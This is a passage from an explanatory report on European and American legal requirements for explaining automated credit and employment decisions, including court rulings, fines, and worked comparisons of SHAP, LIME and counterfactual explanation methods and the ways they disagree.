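This is partly why consumer products rarely explain AI decisions. A shop that gives no reason for a price, or a video app that describes only in general terms how it orders its feed, may be complying fully with the law.

### What regulators have punished

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for its treatment of drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority. This was the largest fine over automated decisions, though explanation was not the main issue. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software, without any human involvement, had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020 and cooperated in the investigation.

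The main breach was that Uber let software make these decisions alone. PPC Land reports a second breach, that Uber did not adequately inform drivers about how it made automated decisions. The summary of the decision does not divide the fine between the two. As reported, neither breach was a refusal to explain a particular decision to a driver who had asked. The case also concerned people who earned their living through Uber, not its passengers.

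Uber disputes the findings and has appealed. The company told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that few drivers were affected, according to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine may be reduced or annulled. An analysis from May 2026 found that courts had annulled, or firms were contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced.

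The known fines for failing to explain a decision to a consumer are far smaller. *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), an interim report by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, describes a €492,000 fine on a financial company. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit records, and the company gave them too little information when they asked why. It accepted the fine and worked hard to improve its procedures, and the commissioner reduced the amount substantially because it cooperated.

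In 2023 Berlin's authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 over a similar case, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. The bank's software had rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit history, who then asked why. Together, the two German fines are about a thousandth of the fine on Uber.

In both German cases, the customers' finances were so good that the refusal made little sense, so they had reason to pursue it. An applicant with an average credit record may have received an equally poor explanation and assumed the bank was right. Regulators who wait for complaints will therefore tend to hear about the most surprising refusals.

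European data protection authorities rarely impose fines. The Dutch authority did so in 0.03% of all its GDPR cases from 2018 to 2023, according to official statistics cited by PPC Land. A European bank that explains its decisions badly therefore runs a small risk of a fine, and the fines so far have been modest for a bank. An American lender faces a different risk, because a refused applicant can sue it for damages.

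The table shows the main rules as they stand in December 2026, including California's, which take effect next month.

| Jurisdiction and law | Trigger | Who must explain | Start date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Software alone makes a decision with significant effects, and the person asks | The firm that decides, or a credit bureau if the lender draws strongly on its score | May 2018 | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
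| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Automated processing plays a part in assessing a consumer's creditworthiness, and she asks | The lender | 20 November 2026, through national law | Each member state decides |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on an Annex III system's output significantly affects a person, and she asks | The deployer | 2 August 2026, but existing systems may be exempt | Mostly up to each member state |
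| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A platform restricts a user's post or account | The platform | February 2024, earlier for the largest platforms | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The firm that decides | 5 February 2026 | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
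| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A lender refuses credit, by whatever method | The lender | 1977 | Actual damages, up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual suit, and action by regulators |
| US: Fair Credit Reporting Act | A credit report leads to a refusal or a higher charge | The firm that used the report | 1971, with scores added in 2011 | Mainly civil penalties that regulators seek |
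| California: rules on automated decision-making technology | Technology replaces or substantially replaces a human in a significant decision, and the consumer asks | The business that uses it | 1 January 2027 | Up to about $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |

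## What the law says an explanation must contain

When a firm must explain a decision to a customer, the GDPR requires "meaningful information", which the firm could try to provide in a sentence, a chart or a page of formulas. The fullest answer so far on what the explanation must contain is in the CJEU's February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which recognised the right to an explanation of individual decisions.

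### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment as CK. An automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her finances as too weak. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic behind its assessment. The bureau went to court and argued that everything it had not already told her was a trade secret.

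The bureau had given CK only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she could not tell from this how the bureau had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but the bureau sent her nothing more. The Vienna city authorities, who were supposed to enforce the decision, thought the bureau had already done enough.

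CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the bureau would have to disclose. The expert said it would have to disclose at least the data about CK that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the bureau had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the bureau's answer.

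The judges had reason to want a check, because the score the bureau had shown CK indicated very good credit, yet the phone company had turned her down as unable to pay €10 a month. They asked the CJEU how much information the GDPR requires a firm to disclose, and what to do about trade secrets.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. It must let her understand which of her personal data went into the decision and how, according to the court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

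A complex formula fails this test, and so does a detailed description of every step in the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The CJEU reasoned that the GDPR lets a person give her view of an automated decision and contest it, and she can't do either properly unless she understands the reasons for it. CK would not know what to dispute from the formula, even if an expert could use it to recalculate her score. A firm also can't refuse to give an explanation on the ground that its model is too complicated.

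The word "actually" also means that if the bureau gave the phone company one assessment and showed CK a more flattering one, it has to disclose the first and explain why the two differ.

The CJEU said the Vienna court could find it enough for the bureau to tell CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. Because the CJEU left the choice to the Vienna court, a firm that sends a counterfactual has good support for doing so but no guarantee that it will be enough.

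The right to check whether the data are correct is separate, and the CJEU found it in another part of Article 15. A firm that respects both rights would send the customer her record along with the explanation, much as Huang and Grote recommended for Aisha's mortgage.

### Who decides what is secret

As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to information about themselves if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a country can't decide in advance a question that requires weighing interests case by case. A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the firm's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies when the explanation contains personal data about other people.

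A firm therefore can't decide for itself that secrecy justifies withholding an explanation. It is less clear how the two interests will be balanced, since the CJEU gave no examples of secrets a customer may or may not see. The customer also has to complain before anyone examines the firm's claim. Still, credit bureaus may have overstated the conflict. They usually want to protect the formula most, and on the CJEU's reasoning a formula would not be an adequate explanation anyway.

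### What national courts and regulators have added

Less than two weeks after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit bureaus and said it expected explanations to meet a high standard. A general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and the bureau would have to address the case of the person who asked. The authority warned that it could fine firms that fell short, and offered to discuss a code of conduct.

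The Austrian Federal Administrative Court applied the CJEU's ruling to another credit bureau on 28 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The bureau had answered a person's request in 2018 with three pages that denied any automated decision-making. The proceedings revealed that it had sent companies scores for this person in 2016 and 2018. The bureau claimed trade secrecy but never showed the court what the secrets were, despite repeated requests. The court gave the bureau four weeks to explain the procedure and principles it had applied. This order repeats the CJEU's standard without specifying what a good answer would contain.

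A regional court in Bavaria was much more precise about what an explanation must contain. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) concerns a woman who applied to one bank after another for a consumer loan, typically of €2,500 to €3,000, and was refused each time. The court ordered the credit bureau to list the data behind each score it had sent to these lenders, and to state for each item what the score would have been without that item.

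Leaving out one item at a time can fail to show what lowered a score. If either of two unpaid bills would be enough to lower it, leaving out one changes nothing because the other still counts, so an item-by-item list would make it look as if neither bill mattered. The court therefore ordered the bureau to group similar items that make no difference on their own and to state what the score would be without the whole group.

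LG Bayreuth considered this clear enough for a customer, who could see what to avoid in future. It thought a formula wouldn't help her and would mainly interest outsiders who wanted the bureau's secrets. It did not believe that anyone could rebuild the scoring system from the figures it had ordered. The woman also received €3,000 in damages for the feeling of powerlessness. She got nothing for the loans, because the banks might have refused her even if the bureau had followed the rules.

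The judges took their method from the CJEU's suggestion, but it covers only changes in the score, not in the loan decision. A woman might learn that she would have scored three points more without a late payment, but not whether that would have been enough for the lender. It's also unclear what a score "without" her length of residence means. Many models require a value for every input, so the bureau would have to choose one, and a different choice would give a different score.

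Other courts have made it harder for consumers to get this far. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), OLG Nürnberg, a higher German court, gave notice that it intended to dismiss a man's appeal. It held that he had to prove the score was decisive for the companies that turned him down, even though he could not see how they decided. The Bayreuth judges had presumed that the score was decisive, since companies pay for the scores. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned an order to explain a score because the lower court had not identified a specific decision that rested on it. It was not enough that a mail-order company had looked up the score and might have used it to refuse payment by instalments.

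Most of the Austrian bureaus that lost had told people almost nothing. The privacy campaign group noyb (2025) published a redacted decision from September 2025 in which the Austrian authority found that a bureau had not even told a consumer that it made automated decisions. A court can rule against a bureau that explained nothing without deciding how good an explanation has to be, so a firm that wants to comply can learn very little from these cases about what to write.

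### How many reasons, and compared with whom?

The European rulings don't set the number of factors an explanation must include. The Bayreuth order covers every item, which could produce a long list for someone with dozens of entries on file, though the CJEU wants explanations to be concise. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a legal commentary on the CJEU's ruling, suggests that the duty arguably extends to how raw data become the values a model uses and how those values become a score, which would require still more detail.

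The newer EU laws don't specify the number either. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) sets out their wording. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act requires an explanation of the "main elements" of the decision and the AI system's role in it.

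American lenders have had more exact instructions for decades. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes an official commentary on Regulation B, and a lender that follows it in good faith has a defence if an applicant sues. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. For example, it must name "age of automobile" if that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to her credit.

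The commentary also describes two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the principal reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The average is taken over applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark in one method, and over all applicants in the other. An invented example with a pass mark of 80 shows why the choice matters.

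| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Card balances | 30 | 32 | 37 |
| Length of residence | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 76 | 81 | 84 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in payment history (4 points) when she is compared with people who just passed, but in card balances (7 points) when she is compared with everyone. Both rankings are correct under the commentary. With three factors, the lender could name both shortfalls, but if the model had forty factors and the notice had room for four, the two comparisons could produce quite different letters.

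A lender may use any other method that gives substantially similar results. Similarity is easy to check for a points table, where each factor has its own points. A neural network has no separate points for a factor such as payment history, so the lender has to estimate them with a method such as SHAP and has no original list to compare the result with. The commentary describes the kind of answer such a lender should give, but not how to produce it.

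American law is therefore clearer than European law about the number of reasons and the comparison group, but it requires less, because the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Giving only "length of residence" as a reason would probably not satisfy the Austrian authority and would not comply with the Bayreuth order.

How accurate an explanation must be is unsettled in both the EU and the United States. "Actually applied" in the CJEU's ruling and "actually considered or scored" in the American commentary both forbid invented reasons, but neither phrase specifies how much error is tolerable when an explanation only approximates what a black box did. An applicant also doesn't necessarily have a right to know how well the score predicts. The woman in Bayreuth had asked for this too, and the court replied curtly that a probability value is a probability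 value.

### Do the methods of XAI meet the standard?

Legal experts who reviewed examples of explanations did not clearly approve any method. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed selected academics and practitioners who work on law and AI several explanations of a hypothetical loan decision made entirely by a bank's software. Some explanations used SHAP values, and others were contrastive, pointing to similar applicants who got a different result. The researchers received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews.

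The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They had mixed views on whether the explanations complied with the GDPR, and State and colleagues could not name one method that did. The experts' judgement depended closely on whether an explanation would help a person exercise their rights, and the CJEU later reasoned in much the same way. The researchers designed their study when the AI Act was still a draft.

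Nine experts are too few to show what lawyers in general think, and no judge has to agree with them. Their judgment that the charts were unclear still deserves attention, because they know the subject professionally and an ordinary applicant would hardly find the charts easier.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, estimated how well ten widely used explanation methods that work on any model meet the Act's requirements. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article of the Act requires, and a formula combined the ratings and requirements into a compliance score between 0 and 1. The table gives some of the ratings for SHAP, LIME and DiCE. LIME fits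 a simple model around a single case, and DiCE searches for several counterfactuals.

| Property | SHAP | LIME | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only factors that influenced the result | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Omits no factor that influenced the result | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Gives similar explanations for similar cases | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps to a few factors | 3 | 3 | 4 |

SHAP does best on faithfulness, but only if the firm calculates exact values, since the faster approximations can be less faithful. DiCE comes closest to the CJEU's suggestion but has the lowest possible rating for stability. A firm that used it to follow that suggestion could give different advice to two applicants with nearly the same finances.

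The ratings are less precise than they look. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT draft them, then revised every one after reading the research on each method, and they warn that a compliance score does not prove compliance. They also rated only the information a method extracts, not how a firm presents it to readers. This may be why SHAP scores so well here even though the experts in the other study struggled with explanations that included it.

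*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European and German law, including data protection and product liability. It found that each area needs explanations with different properties, and that existing methods did not fully satisfy any of the requirements, above all because nobody could be sure the explanations were correct.

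### What guidance and standards add

European guidance is more helpful on what an explanation should contain than on which method to use. The CJEU relied on guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 and their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed. Under the guidelines, firms should find simple ways to state the criteria behind a decision and add "real, tangible examples". One example is a car insurer's app that compares fictional drivers, including one who brakes late and accelerates hard, to show how driving affects the premium.

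According to State and colleagues, an annex recommends as good practice that a firm say which categories of data it uses and why it considers them relevant. The firm should also explain how it builds a profile of the person and uses it in the decision. The list would make a reasonable outline for a letter, but it predates the CJEU's ruling. A firm could also follow most of it by sending every customer the same text, which the Austrian authority regards as probably insufficient.

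In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance describes six kinds of explanation a firm can give: the reasons for the decision, who is responsible for it, what data the firm used, how it made sure the decision was fair, how it tested the system's safety and performance, and what effects the system has. Firms are asked to choose among these according to the situation and the people affected. The guidance is not a statutory code, and it predates Britain's new rules on automated decisions.

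Technical standards are even vaguer for a firm writing to a customer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed four principles in 2021: a system should give reasons, its audience should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should operate only within the limits it was designed for. The institute set no threshold for meeting any of them. The European standards bodies are writing standards for the AI Act, and a company that follows one can presume it complies with the matching requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 is not among those requirements, so even the finished standards won't define when an employer's explanation to a rejected candidate is good enough.

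### Explanation or justification?

All of this assumes that applicants need to know how the system reached its result. Górski thinks they also need to know whether the bank was allowed to reach it that way. In one of his examples, a feature attribution shows that being 55 contributed 40% towards an applicant's rejection, and a counterfactual shows that he would have got the loan at 50, but neither shows whether the bank was allowed to count his age.

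Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification is the reasons that support it. Technical explanations belong to the first. Górski argues that they are often so complex that they obscure the grounds for a decision, so a bank formally complies with the law while its customer learns nothing useful. A justification would defend a loan refusal by legal, procedural and social norms. One such norm is the Consumer Credit Directive's requirement that lenders use relevant and accurate information about a person's finances, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate.

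The guidelines already call for a partial justification when they recommend telling people why the data are relevant. A justification would also have helped CK. Even if the bureau had accurately described its method as equal weighting, that would not have told her why it should use socio-demographic data to judge whether she could pay €10 a month.

The rulings so far give less support to the idea that the law requires a justification. The CJEU asked for the procedure and principles the bureau had applied, but did not say the bureau had to defend them. The Bayreuth court accepted a purely technical account, a list of recalculated scores, as transparent enough. On this reading, a technical explanation can comply as long as an ordinary person can follow and use it.

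A justification alone can also mislead. A bank could refuse someone because of a pattern its model found in her spending, then send a letter citing prudent lending and the size of her debts. The letter might satisfy every norm and still misstate why the bank refused her. American law guards against this by requiring lenders to name the factor they actually scored, however odd it looks.

Górski proposes reading the right to explanation broadly enough to include both a technical account and a justification, although his title suggests a choice between them. Including both is more defensible than choosing one. The applicant learns from the technical account that the bank counted her age or her debt ratio, and from the justification the bank's grounds for doing so, which she can then dispute. But the bank has to establish what its model did before it can justify it, and that requires a method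 it can trust.

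## Choosing among methods that give different answers

A lender that wants to explain its refusals can choose among dozens of methods, and two of them may give the same applicant different reasons. With a black box, it is hard to tell whether one of the methods has made a mistake. A scoring model simple enough to check by hand makes this easier to see. An invented lender uses this one:

score = 620 + 10 × (years of credit history − 8) − (percentage of credit limit used − 30) + (income in thousands − 30)

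The numbers 8, 30 and 30 are the averages for all applicants, so someone average in every respect scores 620. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 600. One applicant has 3 years of credit history, uses 55% of her credit limit and earns 45,000. She scores 560, 40 points short of approval.

### SHAP: dividing up the score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

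The calculation starts with no information about the applicant, when the best estimate of her score is the average, and adds her data one input at a time. Each input moves the estimate. In a complicated model, the size of the move depends on which inputs came earlier, so the Shapley value is the average move over every possible order. For input i out of n inputs, the formula is:

φ(i) = sum over all groups S of [ s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

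S is any group of inputs other than i, including the empty group, and s is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Three inputs have six possible orders, but this lender's model only adds its inputs together, so every order gives the same result. For such linear models, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut that multiplies each input's weight by the input's distance from its average. The shortcut assumes that the inputs are independent.

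- Credit history: 10 × (3 − 8) = −50
- Credit use: −1 × (55 − 30) = −25
- Income: 1 × (45 − 30) = +15

These attributions and the average of 620 add up to her score of 560. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The attributions and the average must add up to the score, a missing input must get an attribution of zero, and an input's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

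The proof leaves open what it means not to know an input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common answers. The software can fill in the missing input with values from applicants in general, or only from applicants who match this one on the known inputs. The two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, and income and credit use rarely are. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that this choice can change an input's attribution even when the model simply adds that input's effect to the rest.

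The lender must also choose whom to compare her with. Suppose approved applicants average 10 years of history, 20% credit use and an income of 50,000. Compared with them, her attributions are −70, −35 and −5. Her income now counts against her, although neither she nor the model has changed. American lenders already face a version of this choice when they pick the principal reasons for a refusal.

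### LIME: fitting a simpler model nearby

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a year before SHAP, approximates the black box around one case. The software invents applicants by altering this one's data, runs the model on each of them, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. It chooses the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

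sum over invented applicants z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The black box gives an invented applicant z the score f(z), and the simple model gives it g(z). Ω(g) penalizes complexity, for example by limiting the number of inputs. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) makes invented applicants count for less the further they are from the real applicant x. D measures distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.

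The original method first reduces each input to "present" or "absent". A version that used the raw numbers would recover the lender's own weights: 10 points per year of history, −1 per percentage point of credit use and 1 per thousand of income. These weights are accurate but the same for every applicant, so they wouldn't show this applicant that her short history lowered her score by 50 points.

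When the black box is not a straight line, the result depends on settings someone has to choose, including D, σ and the number of inputs. Wachter and colleagues showed that local approximations can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even for a model with only one variable. The invented applicants are also a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that the sampling adds uncertainty that users should not overlook. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME because its usual settings break at least one of their conditions, and they worked out settings that make it return Shapley values. This hybrid, Kernel SHAP, works on any model.

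### Counterfactuals: searching for the closest approval

A counterfactual search looks for the applicant most like this one whom the lender would have approved. Wachter and colleagues search for the altered applicant x′ that minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target score y′ is 600 here, and d measures how far x′ is from the real applicant x. The software raises λ, the weight on reaching the target, until the score is close enough. It calculates d by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (the typical gap between an applicant and the median applicant) and adding up the results. A rise of 10,000 in income therefore counts as a small change if incomes vary widely. This measure tends to favour changes to only a few inputs.

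Any one of three changes would bring the applicant to exactly 600:

- four more years of credit history, for a total of seven
- credit use down from 55% to 15%
- income up from 45,000 to 85,000

Which of these is closest depends on the other applicants. If the typical gaps are 4 years, 20 percentage points and 10,000, the distances are 1, 2 and 4, and the search recommends a longer history. If they are 2 years, 25 points and 15,000, the distances are 2, 1.6 and 2.7, and it recommends lower credit use. Wachter and colleagues offered their measure only as a sensible first choice. They noted that philosophers have long disagreed about how to measure closeness between possible worlds, and suggested that people might learn more from several counterfactuals than from one.

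Even the term "counterfactual" has more than one definition. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines it as a set of inputs, none of them unnecessary, that reverses the decision when the software resets them to a default, such as the average. Resetting the applicant's credit history to 8 years raises her score to 610 points, and she gets the loan. Resetting her credit use gives her only 585, and resetting her income lowers her score to 545. By this definition, her refusal has one explanation, her credit history, whereas the search for single changes found three.

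### What the applicant would do next

If the applicant receives the SHAP values, she will probably conclude that her income is fine and that her main problem is a short credit history, which she can only wait out. If she receives the counterfactual about credit use, she may pay down her cards this month. If she receives the one about income, she may look for a better-paid job, although SHAP listed income as a point in her favour. All the answers describe the same formula correctly. They differ because SHAP compares her with the average applicant, while the counterfactuals compare her with the pass mark.

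The SHAP values could also lead her to a second refusal. She might see −25 for credit use and lower her credit use to the average of 30%. That would remove the whole deduction but leave her with 585 points.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example in which the input with the largest attribution has no effect on the decision. A system scores a case on three yes-or-no inputs, A, B and C, and acts if the score is at least 1. The score is A + B + 10AC + 10BC, so a case with all three inputs scores 22. The Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. C raises the score from 2 to 22, but the system would act without C whenever A or B is present, and if both are absent, the score is 0 with or without C.

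A firm could instead calculate Shapley values for the decision itself, counting action as 1 and no action as 0. A and B then get 0.5 each and C gets 0. But a different system that acts only if A and B are both present gives the same three values. Reversing the decision requires removing both A and B in the first system, but only one of them in the second. An applicant who learns that her income and the loan amount were equally important therefore can't tell whether she needs to change one or both.

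A counterfactual is the better choice for advising an applicant on what to do next. A lender that must give an applicant its principal reasons may do better with attributions, since a counterfactual about one input leaves out whatever else lowered her score. A lender that has both duties may need both kinds of explanation.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Because 24 of them thought that the numbers from different methods were not comparable, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One described two explanations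 of the same loan refusal. A past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four are based on the top few features in two explanations: the share that appear in both, the share that also have the same rank, the share that also have the same direction, and the share that match in both rank and direction. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. The choice of measure matters because the same pair of explanations can score differently on each. The two sets of SHAP values above (−50, −25 and +15 against −70, −35 and −5) agree perfectly on four measures but only two-thirds on the two that count direction.

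They then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four data sets. One covered 4,937 American criminal defendants, with seven features each, and another covered 1,000 German loan applicants, with twenty each. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly reversed order. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, perhaps because it had more features to rank. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

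These results may overstate the difficulty for some lenders. Four of the six methods use gradients, which tree-based models don't have, so a lender with such a model would mainly choose between LIME and SHAP.

No direct replication seems to have appeared, although Krishna and colleagues published the work in a journal in 2024. Later researchers have looked for other sources of disagreement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models that made the same predictions and found that their attributions could differ. A lender that replaced its model could therefore have to give applicants different reasons for the same refusals. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, notes that changing a single method's settings can also change its results, and warns that methods in close agreement may all be wrong.

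*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. Data scientists would have fewer conflicts to resolve, but because the training would produce some of that agreement, it would be weaker evidence that the explanations were faithful.

### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half of them from industry, to compare pairs of conflicting explanations. When participants preferred one, they most often said that the method's theory or publication date made it better (33%), that the explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Matching intuition is a poor test of an explanation, because a model may have learned something no expert would expect, and the explanation should reveal it.

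Of the 14 people in the study who had met the problem at work, 12 (86%) described no principled way to resolve disagreements. Seven of those 12 used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no answer. The other two people tried to measure which explanation was more faithful.

A more recent survey suggests little has improved. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, questioned 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, but the 24 who used it named 16 different techniques. Respondents could give several reasons for their choice of method, and 18 cited ease of use or good documentation, 16 popularity and 10 rigorous research. Eight either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

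Greene and colleagues suspected in 2023 that the choice of methods confused practitioners. The survey partly supports this, since 8 of the 34 respondents had not known which method to choose and 9 had not known how to set its parameters. But 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 15 had trouble explaining the results to end users. Only three named regulatory compliance as a goal, so few of these projects would have produced the explanations that the law requires. About three-quarters of respondents still found the methods at least moderately helpful, although people with good experiences may have been more willing to take part.

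Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, found less satisfaction among people who work with software that processes text. They interviewed 15 specialists from companies and universities between December 2023 and September 2024, and 73% reported low satisfaction with current methods. The interviewees didn't agree on what an explanation is, though they mainly wanted explanations to be faithful and simple. Like the respondents in the larger survey, they struggled to judge the quality of explanations. These findings are more relevant to software that screens CVs than to a loan score based on a few numbers.

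All these samples are small, and none represents lenders as a whole. But evaluation comes up as a weak point in all of them, and Verma and colleagues had also reported this from industry in 2021. They wrote that a user with explanations from LIME and a slight variant of it had no quantitative way to tell which was more useful for a given purpose.

### What makes one answer better than another

Researchers who design counterfactual methods usually judge the results by several criteria. Feasibility is whether the person can make the change. Proximity is how small the change is, and sparsity is how few inputs it involves. Stability is whether similar people get similar explanations, not whether the advice still works when the person comes back. The table applies the first three criteria to the refused applicant, using the two sets of typical gaps from earlier. The last row combines one more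 year of history, credit use of 35% and an income of 55,000, which also brings her to 600.

| Change | Inputs changed | Distance, first population | Distance, second population | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four more years of history | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Certain, but slow |
| Credit use down to 15% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Quick, if she has the cash |
| Income up to 85,000 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.7 | Unlikely soon |
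| A smaller change in all three | 3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | Perhaps within a year or two |

Choosing the smallest change (proximity) favours a longer credit history in one population and lower credit use in the other. Choosing the fewest changes (sparsity) rules out the combined change, which may be the most realistic option for someone with little spare cash. The lender could ask the applicant which change she could manage, but most methods produce an answer without her input.

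Sparsity can also conflict with stability. Suppose the lender's software may change only one input and tries credit use first. An applicant with 18 months of credit history needs 55 more points and can get them by paying off her cards completely. An otherwise identical applicant with 17 months needs almost 56, which she can't get by paying off her cards, so the software might recommend waiting more than five years. If the two compared letters, they would reasonably suspect a mistake.

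Knowing more about the model would not settle these conflicts, because the lender's formula is fully known and every change in the table is correct. The choice depends on what the explanation is for, which the formula doesn't determine. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which conditions one wants an explanation to meet. They cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable conditions all at once.

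*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) proves similar limits for counterfactuals. It lists nine desirable properties and shows that no method can satisfy certain combinations of them. For example, no method can always find facts about an applicant such that any change to them would change the decision. The refused applicant has no such explanation. "Three years of credit history" fails because she would also have been refused with two years, and every other fact or group of facts about her could also change in some way without reversing the refusal. The properties lead to five types of counterfactual, but almost all existing methods produce only one of them.

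Black boxes add uncertainty because nobody can read the correct attributions from the model and compare them with a method's output. Researchers instead test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by removing the inputs the method marks as important and checking whether the prediction changes. But a method can pass one such test and fail another, as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, a 2023 workshop paper, compared such tests on tabular data.

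A counterfactual is easier to check, because the lender can run the altered data through the model and see whether the decision changes. Confirming that no smaller change would have worked is harder. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, reviewed the mathematics and concluded that finding the closest counterfactual is computationally hard for most kinds of model. Existing software usually returns a change that works but may not be the smallest. The lender may therefore tell an applicant that she needs $5,000 more income without knowing that $3,000 would have been enough.

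### Calls for firmer foundations

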